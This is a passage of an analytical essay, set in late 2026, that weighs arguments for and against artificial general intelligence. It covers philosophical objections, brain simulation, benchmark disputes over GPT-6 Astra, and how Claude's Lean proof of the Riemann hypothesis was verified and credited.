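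(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, so good past performance guarantees nothing. This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a computer will fail, since people's experience doesn't guarantee their future success either.

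They answer that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. In his review of the 2022 book, Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, questioned how well people cope. He pointed out that the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If such models are good enough for coping, then computers can cope without a perfect model of the world, and if they aren't, people can't cope either. He also doubted that good approximations are always out of reach, since spacecraft reach asteroids even though nobody can solve the equations of motion exactly.

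In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith repeated that machines will never achieve AGI and criticised the benchmark scores cited against their view. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On a harder test built partly from private code, leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

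Leaked solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the harder tasks explain part of the drop and that bad benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible.

They also predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already wrong, since almost every long message a chatbot receives is a sequence nobody has written before. They may mean that models will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3's private games were a reasonable test of that, and Astra did well on them, though it may have trained on similar games.

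### Jaeger and the living cell

Jaeger argues from biology that an organism is an agent because it makes itself. In a cell, for example, enzymes help to produce the enzymes the cell needs, and this self-production gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, staying alive. An algorithm gets its task, data and computer from people, so he concludes that it always acts on somebody else's behalf. He writes that even the smartest language model "never will" set its own goals.

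He also points out that computer designers separate software from hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. Cells have no such separation. A gene is a kind of code, but other genes encode the molecules that read it, and those molecules work only after folding into shape inside the cell.

Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence. He thinks algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning, but can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ill-defined situations or create new ways of representing what they know. Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the last two limits, because the model had to discover the aim of each game and invented its own shorthand for notes. But it played because someone asked it to, so this isn't evidence against his claim about goals.

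That point matters less for AGI than Jaeger suggests. Employees also work towards goals that other people set, and he accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks and have some autonomy. A machine could do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, without wanting anything for itself. Jaeger denies that such a machine would be a living agent, but few people who predict AGI claim that it would be.

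### Could a computer simulate the brain?

The most general reply to all these arguments is that the brain is a physical object. Landgrebe and Smith set the reply out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system with total energy described by H changes over time t according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature.
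3. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system.

If all three are true, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that has not been proved. They add that a simulation would need H, the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could ever measure all this.

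With this reply, they accept that simulation in principle is compatible with their position and argue only that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. This is weaker than Smith's statement that AGI is beyond what is achievable "even in principle". They also assume that building a mind requires copying one exactly. Simon compares this with hurricanes. Nobody can predict a particular storm's exact path weeks ahead, but scientists can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. An AGI would likewise only have to be a working example of intelligence, not a copy of a particular person.

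Landgrebe and Smith could say that any such example would need the same kind of complexity as a brain. Simon doubts that such complexity is necessary and sees no clear reason why computers couldn't have it. He mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for a grid of cells produce intricate, changing patterns, and the training of neural networks, which can be chaotic and is not ergodic.

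Searle had a different answer. He accepted that a computer might simulate a brain, but said the simulation would not think, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet. Jaeger makes the related argument that Turing described what a person can calculate by following rules, and that it is a mistake to treat this as a description of physics. Computers can approximate physical processes, but he doesn't think that makes the processes computations.

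Whether Searle and Jaeger are right depends on what intelligence means. If it means solving problems and answering questions, a good enough simulation has it, just as a simulated calculator really does add. If it means having experiences, a simulated mind may be more like a simulated storm, which isn't wet, and no test of performance would show whether a computer has them.

Penrose is the clearest opponent of the simulation argument itself, because he denies that the relevant physics is computable. He suggested that quantum events in structures inside nerve cells do something no algorithm can reproduce. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states this requires would break down far too quickly in a warm brain to affect thought. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but they haven't shown that brains do anything uncomputable.

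A milder possibility is that brains rely on continuous quantities, such as the exact timing of nerve signals, which digital computers can only approximate. Campero and colleagues note that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate, though an analog device might. No one knows whether the brain uses anything like this. Even if it does, engineers could build machines that aren't digital computers, such as chips that work more like nerve cells. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it "will come out of a biological laboratory".

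## Has AGI already arrived?

Some researchers have argued since 2023 that AGI is already here. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. In November, after an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived too. Those who think AGI is here and those who don't accept most of the same test results, but they disagree about which ones matter and about some facts that nobody has checked yet.

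### The argument from breadth

The first prominent claim came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at the company published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. The report used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which describes it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Many of the tests were odd requests that the model was unlikely to have seen before. GPT-4 proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, wrote code to draw a unicorn, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The report concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI.

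"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete form of AGI. GPT-4 fell short of the paper's own definition because it planned poorly and didn't learn from experience after training. The paper also acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal. Its examples are good evidence of GPT-4's range but not of how often it succeeds. Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't test the claim properly because OpenAI had not disclosed what the model was trained on.

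Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further that year and dropped the word "incomplete". Agüera y Arcas explained his reasoning to Musser in September 2026. Predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Some people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but he sees no such separation between language and other abilities in language models. The models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

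This explains why people can ask a language model to do almost anything, but not how well it will do it. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel is an AI researcher, so a machine that does his work faster than he can would already be well above the average adult on many tasks. His objection makes more sense if AGI has to be original as well as competent.

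In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a more careful case in Nature. They did not require perfection or superintelligence, since nobody expects those of people. Salvaggio quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, which excludes a calculator or a chess program. Depth means doing well in each area. They concluded that language models meet both conditions, and counted success in the Turing test as evidence.

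The definition is fair to machines, because a person who can't do calculus still has general intelligence. But "sufficient" leaves room for judgement. Chen and colleagues look to clear examples of general intelligence to decide how much is enough, and readers can make that comparison differently. They may focus on a model's knowledge of law and chemistry, which exceeds that of nearly any adult, or on the fact that it normally can't remember last week's conversation, which nearly every adult can.

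### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied briefly in Nature and at greater length on Marcus's blog. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say has always required flexible competence in new situations. But Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite, sets no threshold, so it can't be used to show that a particular system falls short. Musser also reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago.

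Their argument about tests is stronger. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test years before ChatGPT by using superficial conversational tricks on non-expert judges. Developers also train models on material that closely resembles the tests. In medical studies from 2025, models kept answering accurately when researchers removed key information, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. Models that can answer correctly without the information are probably not reasoning from it.

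They also point to the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07% a year, which seems tiny if machines can already do what people do. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so a small effect so far is only a weak reason to doubt that AGI has arrived.

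Salvaggio considers it circular to treat human-like text as a sign of thought, because engineers train language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. This is a good objection to the Turing test, where judges assess only that appearance. It is much weaker where something other than a reader's impression decides whether an answer is right. Salvaggio accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

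The philosopher Edward Feser, another critic of the claim, has long compared AI to stage magic, which remains an illusion even when it fools everyone. The comparison fits claims about understanding or experience better than claims about ability, because a program that finds a correct proof has actually found one.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed for Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on the period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies much of the hardware for AI, then said that "AGI has arrived". Both companies profit from enthusiasm about Astra.

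Neither man defined AGI or proposed a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week after the release. The society, which represents researchers in the field, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI.

Some of the proposals are practical. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed that machines should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain by how they built it. The society cited evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for the Lovelace Test and Turing's original game.

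It also listed ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, making a Nobel-worthy discovery and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Both accept success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list when he answered Huang. The list is especially useful because he and Brundage, who disagree about how fast AI will improve, chose the tasks before anyone knew the results.

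Astra's published scores are uneven. It nearly mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. ARC Prize, whose games gave Astra its most striking result, warned that a near-perfect score was not proof of AGI.

The AGI Society also noticed that people were crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. Combining the best results of several systems may overstate what any one of them can do.

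### What the Riemann hypothesis states

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer as numbers grow but follow no obvious pattern. Riemann connected them with the zeta function:

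ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum works when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This is equivalent to a statement about how closely the primes follow their expected number:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

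Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, Li(x) is the usual estimate of that number, and C is a fixed number. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to one trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error stays small in this sense however far one counts.

Mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, they had proved hundreds of results that assume it, and all of these are now better supported.

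### How far the proof has been checked

Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, James Maynard of Oxford University, a Fields Medal winner, said at first that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was correct. He warned that people must make sure a Lean proof proves what they want it to prove.

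Volunteers examined this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was the right one. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where specialists had already examined it.
2. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people, who all obtained the same exported proof.
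3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several programs, in different programming languages, checked the exported proof. For two of them, there are formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The volunteers ran the last check on a file that couldn't execute code, in case the original file contained something malicious. They declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

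The correctness of the proof is settled for practical purposes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the proof could now be wrong only if all the checking programs had undetected faults that let the same error through. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which also passed independent checks.

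Other results that month had weaker support. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a Lean proof about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems that mathematicians had long believed to be different. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the mathematical claims. A computer can verify every step of a proof of the wrong theorem, so it was important that experts had approved the statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand.

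Nobody yet fully understands the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, and its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. Its president said these rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but expected the path to human understanding to be arduous.

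Some mathematicians were unhappy about the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Eugenia Cheng compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Their objections concern how the proof was produced and its value to mathematicians, not whether it is correct.

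### How much was human work?

The main evidence is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

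He gives one example. In the late 1960s the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Arguments of this type rely on a simple fact. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

N ≤ D/m

The more often the zeros repeat, the tighter the limit on N. Repeated zeros are easy to detect for polynomials, because the derivative is zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivative and no obvious substitute for one. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, a technique for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. They applied it many times in a row, with each step imitating one repetition of a zero. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X steps,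 so a sum up to one million would need 1,000. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

By this account, a person chose the approach and the machine supplied the decisive ideas for carrying it out. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge also drew on other people's work. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

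The mathematician works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has reasons to praise Claude, though mathematicians also have reasons to claim credit for themselves. He suggests that he delayed his announcement until Anthropic's shares had begun trading, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore can't have raised the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares.

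Claude had worked on the problem before with less success. In August Anthropic published a new partial result from that work, but reported that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". The company didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof at the time. The November attempt used a newer internal version of Claude, which had Alpöge's guidance and could build on OpenAI's October result, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

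Sam Altman said in November that AI was now mostly smarter than top scientists. The Riemann proof is some evidence for this in mathematics, since a specialist reported that the AI had outpaced him. But he had told it which approach to try, and choosing a promising approach is a large part of what top scientists do.

### From one proof to a singularity

Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035, and in July their estimate had been in the 2040s.

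Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. In his view, the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a large stock of partly enriched uranium, which can't yet make a bomb but shows that the process works.

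His argument depends on how much work can be tested this way. The rules of Go reliably determined who won each of AlphaGo Zero's games, and Lean reliably checks whether a model's proofs are correct. AI engineers can similarly measure whether a new model scores better, but those experiments take time and expensive computing power.

Claims in physics are even harder to verify. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, an OpenAI researcher posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra. Journalists asked in headlines whether Astra had found a theory of everything, but the work remains unverified and contested. A proof checker could confirm its algebra, but testing whether the theory describes nature would require observations.

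Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was close. On 22 November, Musk replied to science communicator Liv Boeree's post about the hypothesis, saying that superintelligence had arrived and adding, "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant or offer specific evidence.

LeCun answered the same day, in a post that NDTV (2026) quotes in full. He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that still couldn't provide level-5 autonomous driving, meaning driving without human help in all conditions. He again compared it with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and added that Musk had billions of hours of driving data. He also said no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

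Other users pointed out that the teenager had 17 years of earlier learning and that driverless taxis are already on the road. Both points are true, but they aren't enough to support Musk's claim. Superintelligence covers most kinds of cognitive task, and a proof in number theory is evidence about only one of them. A single result also can't show the runaway improvement that a singularity requires.

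LeCun's answer also has a weakness, because it relies on physical skills, which not every definition of AGI counts. A machine that outdid every scientist, lawyer and programmer would be extraordinary even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. His examples are better evidence against the broader claim that machines have overtaken people in everything.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes concern facts, and some observation could in principle resolve each of them.

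| Disputed fact | Position in early December 2026 | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann proof correct? | Nearly everyone who has checked it says yes | Already settled, unless someone finds a fault shared by all the checking programs |
| Could Claude have found it without a mathematician's guidance? | Unknown | The same model solves an open problem of similar difficulty from its statement alone, and Anthropic publishes the complete record |
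| Does this ability extend to work that no program can check? | Unclear | Specialists judge long projects in law, history or medicine without knowing who did them, and the failures are counted too |
| Can models keep learning after release? | Not in ordinary products | A model gets steadily better at a job over several months while its developers leave it alone |
| Can AI drive anywhere a person can? | No, only in prepared areas | Cars without remote help or special maps drive safely in unfamiliar towns and in ordinary bad weather |
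| Has AI begun to accelerate its own improvement? | Disputed | Progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held steady |

Testing Claude's independence requires a new problem, because the training data for future models may include the Riemann proof. Failure on one of the Clay Institute's remaining problems would show little, since people have failed to solve them too. A better test would use many open problems of moderate difficulty, chosen by mathematicians outside the companies, and give half of them to the model alone and half to the model with a specialist's guidance.

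None of these tests would settle the disputes over definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is enough, so for him AGI arrived with the first large language models, whatever further tests show. Chen and colleagues also require depth, but a model could have both and still fail the stricter test of Hendrycks and colleagues because it can't store new long-term memories.

Brockman's statement is harder to classify because he did not define AGI. If he meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, he made a factual claim. Employers could test it by giving Astra and experienced staff the same assignments across a representative range of jobs, then comparing the results and how much supervision each needed.
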